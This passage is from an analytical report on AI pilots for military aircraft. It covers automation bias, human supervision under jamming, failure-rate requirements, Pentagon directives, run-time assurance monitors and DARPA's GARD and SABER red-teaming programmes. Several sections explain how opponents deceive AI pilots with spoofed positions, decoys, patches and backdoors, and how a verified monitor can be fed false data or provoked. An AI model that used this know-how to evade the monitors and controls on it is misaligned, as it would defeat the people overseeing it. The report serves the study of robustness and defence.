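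These mistakes were hard to catch partly because they were extremely rare. A supervisor could watch the software classify thousands of tracks correctly before it got one wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Two wrongful shootings in 41,000 flights is roughly one in 20,000, but enemy missiles were also rare, so friendly aircraft accounted for two of the eleven engagements, or 18 per cent.

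The board also found that the system had performed very well against its intended targets, succeeding in eight of the nine engagements and probably in the ninth. The crews therefore had reason to trust it, and their trust was misplaced only in unusual cases, when their judgement mattered.

After the second shooting, the US Air Force took control of every Patriot launch. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so this rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule did no harm. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. According to Armed Forces Journal, an Army research team also asked what level of expertise the job required. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes continued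 in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. An enemy using counter-AI techniques would try to cause such events.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that it can persist even when people have information that contradicts the system. A supervisor with this bias may follow a wrong recommendation, or may miss a problem because no alarm sounded. Missing a problem is the bigger danger when an enemy deceives an AI pilot, because the deceived pilot usually detects nothing that would trigger an alarm.

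*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half of the types of recommendation were deliberately wrong. The study compared the cadets with 702 young people who had attended university, taken from the survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries used in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

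In the easier rounds, people could check the AI's advice against features visible in the picture, but the civilians still followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of trials. Across the whole experiment, the cadets changed their answers just over half as often as the civilians. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, but hearing this made no significant difference to the civilians.

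The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI helped, though they say they can't prove it. A simpler possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, so they had less reason to take advice. In practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, little better than chance. If skill explains the difference, a good pilot may be a good supervisor, which supports Roper. But Hawley warns that operators lose skill when automation does their work, so a pilot who mostly watches an AI fly may gradually become a worse judge of it.

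The experiment probably also made errors easier to catch than they would be in service. Its AI gave bad advice half the time, and no air force would field an AI pilot that unreliable. The researchers cite earlier work in which people made more automation errors when the machine was consistently accurate. The harder rounds, in which one identifying feature was hidden and people could not check the advice by eye, were closer to the situation of an operator whose only view comes through a deceived aircraft.

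People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the answer. People also make mistakes when they can see the target directly and have no AI to mislead them. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew past a pair of US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi gunships and shot them down, killing 26 people. Newdick explains that the helicopters' external fuel tanks made them look more like gunships, and that the crew of a radar aircraft knew friendly helicopters were in the area but didn't tell the pilots.

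### Taking back control

After spotting a problem, the person still has to take over. Hawley says there is considerable evidence that people watching an automated system are slower to detect a fault than people operating it, and slower to respond correctly afterwards. They have to work out what the system was doing before they can correct it. Simulator practice is of limited help because the extreme situations in which people need to intervene are the hardest to simulate. Even the safety pilot watching the spoofed helicopter fall at White Sands took over only just above the ground.

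Recent flights give little indication of how well fighter pilots would do. Moscioni reports that the two pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take the controls during its mock dogfights in 2023. By the end of 2024 the jet had made more than 20 flights with at least 12 different AI pilots. That record is encouraging about the software's ordinary behaviour, but nobody was trying to deceive it. And a pilot who never sees the AI fail can't use its failures to learn the instinct that Roper described.

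A human who supervises several aircraft at once may also lose track of them. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) describes a simulator study in which five military helicopter pilots assigned tasks to as many as seven drones. The pilots sometimes had to look at a named drone on the map while cameras tracked their eyes. The median time to find it was 0.48 seconds with two drones and 0.80 with three. The researchers concluded that pilots began to lose track beyond two drones, a worse result than expected.

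The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the median fell back to 0.54 seconds with four drones and none of the differences was statistically significant. Response times varied more with six or seven drones. The pilots sometimes looked first at the wrong drone, often one they had recently given a task. A delay of a few tenths of a second would hardly matter in long-range combat, but taking over the wrong aircraft would. The test also measured only whether pilots knew where a drone was, which is much easier than knowing whether someone had deceived it.

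Reports on the US Air Force's uncrewed jets have focused on getting pilots to trust them. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* describes winning operators' trust as the harder part of bringing the aircraft into service. In July 2026 Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, said trust had to build up through simulations and exercises. Defense News (2026) quotes him as saying that in simulated battles, crews with the drones were soundly beating crews without them and losing no crewed fighters. He gave no figures, and the teams' success in these battles doesn't show whether pilots noticed when a drone was wrong.

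Hawley agrees that trust should come from experience, but he wants it to include difficult cases, so that crews learn when to be suspicious. Pilots who train in simulated battles where the drones nearly always perform well could develop the complacency he saw in Patriot crews. An air force could use the same simulators to test Roper's idea, by deceiving some of the drones without warning the pilots and recording how many of the deceived drones they catch.

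### Comparing solo and supervised aircraft

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much depends on the link. Suppose a solo aircraft fails in 20 per cent of its missions. A human supervisor halves this to 10 per cent while the link works. An aircraft designed to depend on its supervisor fails in 80 per cent of missions when it loses the link. If it loses the link in a share q of missions, its overall failure rate is

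0.10(1 − q) + 0.80q = 0.10 + 0.70q.

This is below the solo aircraft's 20 per cent only if q is less than 0.10/0.70, or about 14 per cent. If the aircraft can instead carry on alone after losing the link, it then fails as often as the solo aircraft, and its overall rate is

0.10(1 − q) + 0.20q = 0.10 + 0.10q.

That can't exceed 20 per cent, however often the link fails.

| Missions in which the link fails | Solo aircraft fails | Aircraft that depends on the link fails | Aircraft that can continue alone fails |
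|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 17% | 11% |
| 14% | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 20% | 31% | 13% |
| 60% | 20% | 52% | 16% |

Ukrainian jammers are claimed to stop 65 per cent or more of radio-controlled drones. Most of those drones are cheap and fly near the front, and a fighter-sized drone could carry better antennas and radios. But even a much lower rate of loss would exceed the 14 per cent limit for an aircraft that depends on its radio link. On these numbers, an aircraft needs to be able to operate alone, as the advocates of autonomy argue, but a human supervisor would still improve it, as Roper argues.

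### Human error, delay and the link itself

So far the supervisor has only prevented failures, but a real one would also cause some by overruling software that was right. If the supervisor rescues half of the missions that would have failed and spoils a share f of the 80 per cent that would have succeeded, the failure rate with a working link is 0.10 + 0.80f. Spoiling one good mission in eight (f = 0.125) brings the failure rate back to 20 per cent, the same as with no supervisor. Delay can also cause failures, because a shot that waits for approval may come too late.

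A working link can also cause failures, because an aircraft that transmits may reveal its position. When the link fails in 30 per cent of missions, a supervised aircraft that can continue alone has an advantage of 7 percentage points over one without a supervisor. If its transmissions led to the loss of more than 7 aircraft in every 100 missions, it would do better with its radio off. It could listen without transmitting, but then its supervisor would receive no information from it. An attacker could also exploit the link by forging an order or breaching the supervisor's computers.

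An enemy will probably jam the link when the mission is hardest and the aircraft most needs supervision. Suppose again that jamming affects 30 per cent of missions, but that a solo aircraft now fails in half of those and 7 per cent of the rest, so its overall failure rate is still about 20 per cent. A supervisor can help only in the missions without jamming. Halving the failure rate in those missions lowers the overall rate to about 17.5 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when the link failed at random.

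### After the link fails

The aircraft first has to detect that it has lost the link, which is difficult because links fade during turns and then recover. If it waits only a second before switching to unsupervised flight, a short burst of jamming can trigger the switch, but if it waits a minute, it may fly without instructions for most of a fight.

An aircraft that loses its link to the human operator needs a rule for what to do next. Turning for home is cautious, but Ukrainian jamming units have shown that an enemy can exploit it. Circling until the link returns lets the enemy predict the aircraft's position. Continuing the mission denies the enemy an easy way to stop it, but the AI pilot must then handle any deception without human help.

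The aircraft could follow different rules for different actions while the link is down. It could keep defending itself but not attack anything new, and it could vary its route home so that an enemy can't easily predict it. When the link comes back, the supervisor will need time to catch up. If the aircraft immediately requested a decision about a shot, the supervisor would face the same conditions as the Patriot crews.

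### Approval, veto or limits set before take-off

A human can control an aircraft's weapons by approving each shot, by watching and stopping bad shots, or by setting limits before the flight. These arrangements differ most when the operator doesn't respond, because the aircraft then can't fire under the first but can under the other two.

| Arrangement | If the operator says nothing | If the link fails | Main weakness |
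|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | The aircraft holds its fire | It can't fire | An enemy can disarm it by jamming |
| Supervision with a veto | The aircraft fires | It fires unchecked, unless its designers forbid this | A lapse of attention lets a wrong shot through |
| Limits set before take-off | The aircraft acts within its limits | Nothing changes | The planners may not foresee the situation |

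Suppose an operator responds in time in 60 per cent of cases and always judges correctly. An aircraft that needs approval to fire will lose 40 per cent of its good shots, while one that fires unless vetoed will take 40 per cent of its bad ones. Requiring approval therefore suits attacks in which a mistake would be worse than a missed opportunity, and a veto suits defence against something that will kill people if nobody stops it. Hawley still favours near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because the operators could not keep up.

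The F/A-18 case shows how human control can weaken without anyone intending it. Commanders thought that keeping the launchers on standby let them approve each shot. The order to get ready removed that protection and left the crew with, at most, a veto on a missile about to launch. For human approval to be effective, the command to fire has to be separate from every other command.

Limits set in advance might confine an aircraft to one area, a set period and certain kinds of target. The people who set them have hours to think and can consult many sources, and an enemy cannot jam a decision already made. But the aircraft applies the limits using its own sensors. A false satellite position could show it inside its permitted area when it was outside, and a decoy could meet its definition of a permitted target. The limits may also be wrong from the start. The Patriot's definition of a radar-homing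 missile, for example, was broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land.

An air force can combine these arrangements. For instance, it can set an area before take-off, require human approval for attacks inside it, and let the aircraft defend itself without approval.

### When failing safely matters more than finishing

The comparison of solo and supervised aircraft counted every failure equally, whether the aircraft returned without attacking or bombed the wrong people. Humanitarian critics would reject that, because the two failures are very different.

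Suppose one in twenty of the solo aircraft's failures is an attack on the wrong people, so that 1 per cent of its missions end in such an attack and 19 per cent in an ordinary failure. An aircraft that turns back when it loses the link fails in 80 per cent of the same missions, but attacks nobody when it fails. If a wrongful attack is C times as bad as an ordinary failure, the average harm per mission is 0.19 + 0.01C for continuing alone and 0.80 for turning back. Turning back is therefore better whenever C is greater than 61. Many people would consider an attack on a crowded playground far more than 61 times as bad as an ordinary failure.

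Air forces can reply that an ordinary failure isn't always harmless. If an uncrewed jet turns back while protecting a crewed fighter, the fighter's pilot may die. This argument is strongest for defensive missions and much weaker for a planned strike on a target that will still be there the next day. An enemy who jams the link to make an aircraft hold its fire also gains less if the aircraft can return when the link is working.

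Critics who think a person should make every decision to kill would keep the rule whatever the value of C. Their position still requires a supervisor who really decides, and Hawley doubts that an inadequately trained crew does. He calls a machine in such a crew's hands "a de facto fully automated system".

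## How robust would a solo AI pilot need to be?

Jamming can cut even a supervised aircraft off from its human supervisor, so an air force has to decide what failure rate it can accept from a solo AI pilot. The aircraft's price sets one limit on that rate, but errors that kill people or disable a whole fleet must be much rarer.

### What a cheap aircraft allows

If an air force risks nothing but the aircraft, its expected loss on each mission is

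expected loss = p × C,

where p is the chance of losing the aircraft and C is its price. Suppose a crewed fighter costs $100 million and the air force loses it on 2 per cent of missions. The expected loss is $2 million. A drone at $25 million has the same expected loss at 8 per cent, so at a quarter of the price the air force can lose it four times as often. At the $3 million that one early American programme aimed for, it could lose the drone on two missions in three.

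This is the main argument for attritable aircraft, and American policy is moving towards them. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes it as part of a shift from costly weapons to cheaper autonomous ones.

The calculation favours the drone too much if the drone completes fewer missions than the fighter. Dividing pC by the share of missions completed, s, gives the cost of each success. If the fighter completes 90 per cent of its missions and the drone 45 per cent, each success costs $2.2 million with the fighter and $4.4 million with the drone. The air force would have to halve the drone's loss rate, to 4 per cent, to make these costs equal. But the calculation leaves out the fighter's pilot, whom most air forces would value above any aircraft.

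The rate at which factories can build replacements also limits how many aircraft a fleet can lose. After ten missions, a fleet that loses 2 per cent of its remaining aircraft per mission still has 82 per cent of its original number, while one that loses 8 per cent has 43 per cent. Even if the budget covers the second fleet's losses, it may run out of aircraft before the manufacturer can replace them.

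### What the price does not cover

A deceived aircraft can also attack civilians or its own side. If w is the chance of that on each mission and H is the harm, the expected cost becomes

pC + wH.

Buying a cheaper drone reduces C but leaves H as it was, because a missile does the same damage whatever the launching aircraft cost.

An air force can accept losing cheap aircraft more often, but if it buys more of them, they must choose targets more reliably to avoid increasing the total harm. Suppose one mission in 10,000 ends in an attack on the wrong people. A hundred aircraft that each fly once a day would make such an attack every 100 days on average. If the air force spent the same money on 400 aircraft at a quarter of the price, it would happen every 25 days. To keep the total unchanged, each cheap aircraft would have to be a quarter as likely as an expensive one to attack the wrong people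 on each mission.

Friendly forces are at particular risk because the US Air Force wants its drones to fly beside crewed fighters. A $25 million drone that mistakes one of those fighters for an enemy could destroy a $100 million aircraft and kill its pilot.

The risk of escalation is harder to estimate. A drone that follows a false satellite navigation signal across a neutral country's border, or fires on its aircraft, might bring that country into the war. An error rate measured in peacetime is a poor guide to this risk, because an enemy who wanted such an incident would choose the time and place.

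### One flaw in a whole fleet

Average losses may also not show how bad a single day could be. Suppose an air force sends out 100 aircraft and an enemy has a 5 per cent chance of fooling each. If the failures are independent, the air force loses about five aircraft on average, and the chance of losing more than ten is only about 1 per cent. If instead all 100 run the same software, and the enemy has a 5 per cent chance of finding one flaw that defeats it, the average loss is still five, but there is a 5 per cent chance of losing all 100 aircraft and a 95 per cent chance of losing none.

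Flying several different policies changes the odds again. The table assumes that each policy has one flaw, that the enemy has a 5 per cent chance of finding it, and that finding one flaw doesn't help the enemy find the others.

| Fleet of 100 aircraft | Average loss | Chance of losing 25 or more | Chance of losing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 5 | Under one in a billion | Practically zero |
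| One policy with one flaw | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| Four policies, each on 25 aircraft | 5 | 18.5% | 1 in 160,000 |

With four policies instead of one, the enemy is more likely to find at least one flaw, so the air force suffers serious losses more often but almost never loses the whole fleet. Using four policies is therefore better if the air force can keep fighting with 75 aircraft, but worse if it needs 90. If the policies share flaws, the odds would be closer to those for one policy.

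Even a weak connection between failures matters. If ρ is the correlation between any two aircraft's failures, the standard deviation of the number lost from a fleet of n is

√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

For 100 aircraft and p = 0.05, the spread is 2.2 when ρ is 0, 7.2 when ρ is 0.1, and 21.8 when ρ is 1. A correlation of only 0.1 more than triples the spread.

An air force could base its robustness requirement on the largest loss it can bear. Suppose it has 100 aircraft and wants at most a 1 per cent chance of losing more than 20 in one operation. If failures are independent, each aircraft can have up to a 12 per cent chance of being fooled. If they all share a flaw that would fool every aircraft, the enemy's chance of finding it must be no more than 1 per cent.

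These figures assume that the whole fleet flies at once. If ten aircraft fly each day and the air force notices and corrects the problem in two days, it loses 20. It might also ground the other 80 while engineers look for the cause, which would keep them out of the battle without the enemy having to attack them.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires testing and training that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The same clause in the 2012 version mentioned adaptive adversaries but not countermeasures, and it required testing and training to "ensure" that the weapon would work as expected. Scharre (2023) pointed out that "sufficient confidence" is the softer standard. It is also more realistic,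 since no test programme can ensure success against an enemy who adapts, but somebody then has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

The directive covers counter-AI techniques, since its definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and infiltration of the supply chain. Developers must reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive distinguishes this from the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fired would achieve that. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds. The standard of testing must match the potential consequences of an unintended attack. Individual programmes may have their own figures, perhaps classified.

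How closely senior officials examine a solo AI pilot depends on who chooses its targets. If the aircraft can select and attack targets without further human intervention, it counts as autonomous and generally needs approval from three senior officials before development and three before it enters service. A large enough change in the expected countermeasures can require a new review. An aircraft that only attacks a particular enemy formation chosen by a person counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from this review, even if it flies the whole mission alone. It still has to withstand countermeasures, but a false track could lead it to the wrong formation. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 text also does neither, though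 it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon had issued the update by December. The House Armed Services Committee also approved a bill that would require an update, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but it was uncertain whether the Senate's more detailed draft would become law.

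The White House memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", but does not specify the level. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for testing of safety, security and robustness within each system's defined uses, and Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Neither sets a permitted failure rate. The memorandum's wording fits counter-AI techniques better than NATO's, because an enemy will try to push an aircraft outside the uses its designers defined.

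Civil aviation regulators expect each type of catastrophic failure in a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can design to that figure because worn parts and faulty circuits fail at rates they can estimate. The rate at which an enemy fools an AI pilot depends on how hard the enemy tries and what it has learned, so a military figure would also have to specify the enemy. For instance, an air force might require fewer than one wrongful attack in 100,000 missions against an opponent who has captured one aircraft and had six months to study it.

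The institutions behind the American rules are also understaffed. The directive takes its definition of "robust AI" from a wider Pentagon plan for responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026. The division responsible for the work had filled three of its ten posts.

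The GAO also surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use. The directive requires such monitoring before an autonomous weapon enters service, though it may not cover some of the ten projects because they were not weapons.

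Military doctrine has begun to anticipate less human supervision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting principles revised in April 2026 describe AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and acknowledge that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

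### Run-time assurance

An air force can meet part of a strict requirement without making the AI pilot more robust. Run-time assurance adds a simpler, verified monitor that overrides the AI pilot when the AI is about to break a set limit. Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which American F-16s have carried since 2014, overrides human pilots in the same way.

Many times a second, the monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from the navigation system and calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up hard. It then compares that path with a stored terrain map. The pilot keeps control as long as the path clears the ground by a set margin. When waiting any longer would reduce the clearance below that margin, the monitor rolls the wings level, pulls up, and hands control back once the aircraft is clear.

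The height needed for an escape over flat ground is roughly

h = vt sin θ + (v²/a)(1 − cos θ).

Here v is speed, θ is the angle of the dive, t is the time the aircraft takes to roll and begin its pull-up, and a is the acceleration that bends its path upwards. The first term is the height lost before the pull-up begins and the second is the height lost during it. With v = 200 m/s, θ = 30 degrees, t = 1 second and a = 40 m/s², about four times gravity, h is 100 + 134, or 234 metres. With a margin of 50 metres, the monitor would not intervene at 400 metres but would take over at about 284.

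The calculation is the same whether a human or a neural network is flying. The monitor doesn't depend on how the network works, because it allows a command only if an escape will still be available afterwards. If the aircraft starts with an escape available and every command preserves one, it will always have one. The monitor can therefore stop a dive into the ground whether the cause is a programming error, a backdoor or an opponent who has learned to beat the policy. Similar monitors can keep an aircraft inside a permitted area, within the stresses its wings can bear, or away from friendly aircraft whose positions are available to it.

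The guarantee holds only if the monitor's information is correct. If a false satellite position makes it look up the wrong part of the map, and the real ground is 300 metres higher, it will act too late. It also needs an accurate model of how the aircraft will respond. A miscalculated weight and balance, like the one behind the YFQ-42A crash, could make it overestimate how sharply the jet would climb.

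A learned safety module doesn't offer the same protection as a verified monitor. In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* (2022), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained two networks to guide a simulated civil aircraft through traffic, one to reach the destination and one to keep a safe distance. They then altered what the aircraft observed. Attacks chosen to undermine safety caused as many collisions as constant interference, with about a quarter as many attacks. The safety network had learned from examples, so it could misjudge an altered input like the other network. A verified monitor applies a fixed rule, so an attacker has to falsify the measurements that the rule uses.

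### Why the monitor cannot recognise a false target

Collision avoidance works because engineers can define the danger using data the aircraft already has, such as the height of a hill on a terrain map. No map identifies every vehicle and aircraft in a war. If the AI pilot mistakes a decoy for a missile launcher, a monitor that receives only the label "missile launcher" and a position will not detect the mistake. Giving the monitor the images would make it another image classifier with the same weaknesses.

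Engineers can substitute simpler rules. For example, a monitor could forbid shots at anything flying slower than sound, which would protect airliners. But it would also protect most enemy fighters, which usually fly slower than sound too. An enemy could also try to forge the speed that the radar measures. A rule that forbids all attacks outside a set area is easier to enforce, but it can't distinguish an army lorry from a civilian one inside the area.

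A different kind of monitor looks for signs that the AI itself is performing badly. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, recommends such monitors partly because testers can't try every possible backdoor trigger. It suggests them for attacks that lower the AI's overall performance. They could miss a single confident mistake about one target, which may not change overall performance.

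### How an opponent could provoke it

An opponent who can't get past a monitor may still be able to exploit it. In the example above, the aircraft takes nearly four seconds to escape by rolling level and pulling up. An opponent who drew it into a low, steep dive would know roughly where it was about to go. Feeding the aircraft a false position could trigger the same manoeuvre over flat ground, and a monitor that prevents mid-air collisions might turn the aircraft away from any other that flew straight at it.

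Designers can make the monitor's takeover less useful to an enemy. They can keep the margin small so that the monitor acts only at the last moment, but this leaves less room for errors in the map or position. They can also calculate several escape paths, such as climbing turns to the left and right, and vary the choice when more than one is safe. Training the policy with the monitor switched on would also help, because the policy would lose points whenever an opponent exploited the takeover and would learn to stay away from the limit.

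### Requirements for different missions

A decoy aircraft needs the least robust AI pilot because its job is to draw fire. An air force loses little if the enemy tricks a decoy into turning home, as long as it stays away from neutral countries and doesn't crash on people. The pilot's tactics can be crude if a monitor enforces those limits. The pilot needs to be more robust when crewed aircraft depend on the decoys to get past air defences, because a flaw that all the decoys share could then expose the crews behind them.

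For reconnaissance, accurate reports matter more than the aircraft's survival. If a drone reports an empty field as a missile site, another aircraft may bomb the field. Each report should therefore include the original sensor data and an estimate of its uncertainty, so that a person or a second aircraft can check it before anyone attacks. Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to unarmed aircraft, so its standard for resisting countermeasures covers the jet that drops the bomb but not the unarmed drone that found the target, even though a mistake by either would kill the same people.

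Air combat needs separate standards for manoeuvring and firing. The loss calculation can set the manoeuvring standard, which requires only that the AI pilot cost less than a crewed fighter doing the same job against the same enemy. The limit on shared flaws should be much stricter, because an enemy who learns to beat the drones escorting crewed fighters can then attack the fighters. The firing standard depends on what other aircraft are nearby. A solo aircraft might reasonably shoot at long range in a closed area with no friendly aircraft nearby, but hold its fire in an otherwise identical situation near an airline route.

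Ground attack needs the strictest standard for choosing targets, though the standard can be looser when people have chosen a fixed target before take-off. The aircraft then has to determine its own position, and a monitor can cancel the attack if its position sources disagree. Finding moving targets without human help is much harder because civilian vehicles usually outnumber military ones.

Suppose an area contains 99 civilian lorries for every missile launcher, and the software recognises 90 per cent of launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of lorries for launchers. For every 100 vehicles it examines, it would report 0.9 real launchers and 0.99 lorries on average, so more than half of its targets would be civilian. To reduce the civilian share to one target in a hundred, it could mistake only about one lorry in 11,000 for a launcher. Few people would accept even that result, and the software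 would have to achieve it while an enemy was disguising launchers as lorries.

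## Can tests show that it is robust enough?

An air force that has chosen a maximum failure rate still has to show that its AI pilot stays below it. Suppose the AI pilot fails a share p of its missions and flies n independent tests. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the failure rate at which a perfect run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

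(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 missions without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A single failure raises the number of missions they need to show this with the same confidence by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Missions needed with no failures | Missions needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | About 38 | About 59 |
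| 1% | About 300 | About 474 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | About 474,000 |

An air force could check in a few weeks of flying whether a drone's loss rate stays within 8 per cent, which might be acceptable for a cheap drone. Flight tests could not show that fewer than one mission in 100,000 ends in an attack on the wrong people, because that would take 300,000 missions, or 82 years at ten a day.

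If all 27 of the X-62A's infrared intercepts in 2026 counted as successes, and there were no failed attempts, they would support a limit of 3/27, or about 11 per cent. That limit is optimistic because the jet made the 27 intercepts in only eight flights. Intercepts on the same flight share the weather, the target aircraft and the condition of the sensor, so they may succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only eight independent trials, and the exact formula would give a limit of about 31 per cent. Both limits apply only to similar targets in similar conditions.

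Software updates make the problem worse because each new version of a policy is, strictly, a new pilot, and the count of missions starts again. If an air force updated the software so often that each version flew only 20 missions, a perfect record would support an upper limit of about 14 per cent on the failure rate. Engineers can repeat millions of simulated missions overnight, but those show only how the new version performs in the simulator.

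### Why an enemy breaks the formula

The formula works only if future missions resemble the tests. An enemy has a reason to make sure that they don't. If f(s) is the chance that the AI pilot fails in situation s, testing and war measure different things:

failure rate in testing = E[f(s)], averaged over the test situations

failure rate against a perfect enemy = max of f(s), over the situations that the enemy can create.

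Suppose the AI pilot always fails in one situation that comes up by chance once in a million missions. Ten thousand random tests would have a 1 per cent chance of including it. An enemy who finds the situation and can create it nine times out of ten would raise the failure rate to 90 per cent. The Go program KataGo had a weakness of this kind, which ordinary games against strong players had not exposed.

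More random tests barely help, so testers need people who deliberately look for the worst case. This group is called a red team, and it is authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. If a red team finds none, that proves little, because the next team might have a better idea.

The same statistics apply to red teams, with each team counting as one trial however many flights it makes. Even if ten independent teams with the enemy's skills, time and access all failed, the upper limit on an eleventh team's chance of success would still be about 26 per cent. Real teams are also not fully independent, since they read the same research and try many of the same ideas.

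### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on attacks of this kind. It announced the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019 to develop defences. GARD's public products included Armory, a free testbed that runs standard attacks against a proposed defence, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. These let researchers compare defences under the same conditions. But a defence that withstands a standard set of attacks may fail against an attack designed to defeat it, as a drone's monitor did against the redesigned umbrella patterns.

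GARD did not settle how well attacks work in the field. In March 2025 DARPA launched its successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA started the programme because the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", according to the programme's page, DARPA's *SABER*. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explained that researchers had demonstrated most attacks in laboratory conditions, with complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. RAND's researchers had found this gap between the laboratory and the field reassuring. DARPA is more cautious, since attacks that nobody has tried in the field may work there.

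DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes a plan to build a red team and have it attack two existing military systems: an off-road vehicle that drives itself to a destination and a rotary-wing drone that carries out reconnaissance or strike missions. The vehicle was likely to have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, a laser scanner and radar, while the drone would probably have only the two kinds of camera. The red team tries to lower the vehicle's average speed and the drone's rate of completed missions. These measures are more useful than the detection scores in most patch research, because a detector can miss an object without harming the mission.

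Each system goes through a nine-month exercise with four experiments of about a week, in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. In the other three it uses tools that contractors have developed for the programme. The team may combine printed patterns, computed attacks, hacking and electronic warfare.

Nathaniel Bastian, the US Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, thinks earlier work focused too much on the model itself. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) identified eight places where an enemy could interfere with an AI system. They range from the surroundings where it collects training data, through its sensors, databases and finished model, to the scene in front of it on a mission. For example, an enemy might break into a computer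 to copy a model, then use the copy to design a better pattern. Bastian noted that no published work had combined all four kinds of attack in this way.

The red team's access matters as much as its tools. The solicitation offered it no passwords, no preinstalled hidden entrances and no early copy of the model. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA's answers to bidders, added that the exercises would compare four levels of access: white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box. Hidden-box usually means that the attackers can't even send the model test inputs. This comparison could be SABER's most valuable result, because it would show how much an enemy gains by capturing an aircraft. RAND's test on small pictures and the Go experiments gave opposite answers to that question.

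### What SABER's score measures

DARPA scores the red team with the formula

effectiveness = 1/(θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C),

where P is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance, and T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to lie between zero and one. The weights θ reflect how much each matters. The programme's target is to raise the score by 40 per cent between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

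The score includes time (T) and cost (C) because RAND was right that an attack has to be worth the trouble. However, the score can rise without the attacks doing any more damage. With equal weights, an attack that leaves a vehicle with 80 per cent of its speed (P = 0.8) and has T and C of 0.5 each scores 1.67. Cutting T and C to about 0.24 each raises the score by 40 per cent, though the vehicle is no slower. The score therefore measures the attackers' progress. A buyer who wants to know how robust the drone is would need to see P on its own, at each level of access.

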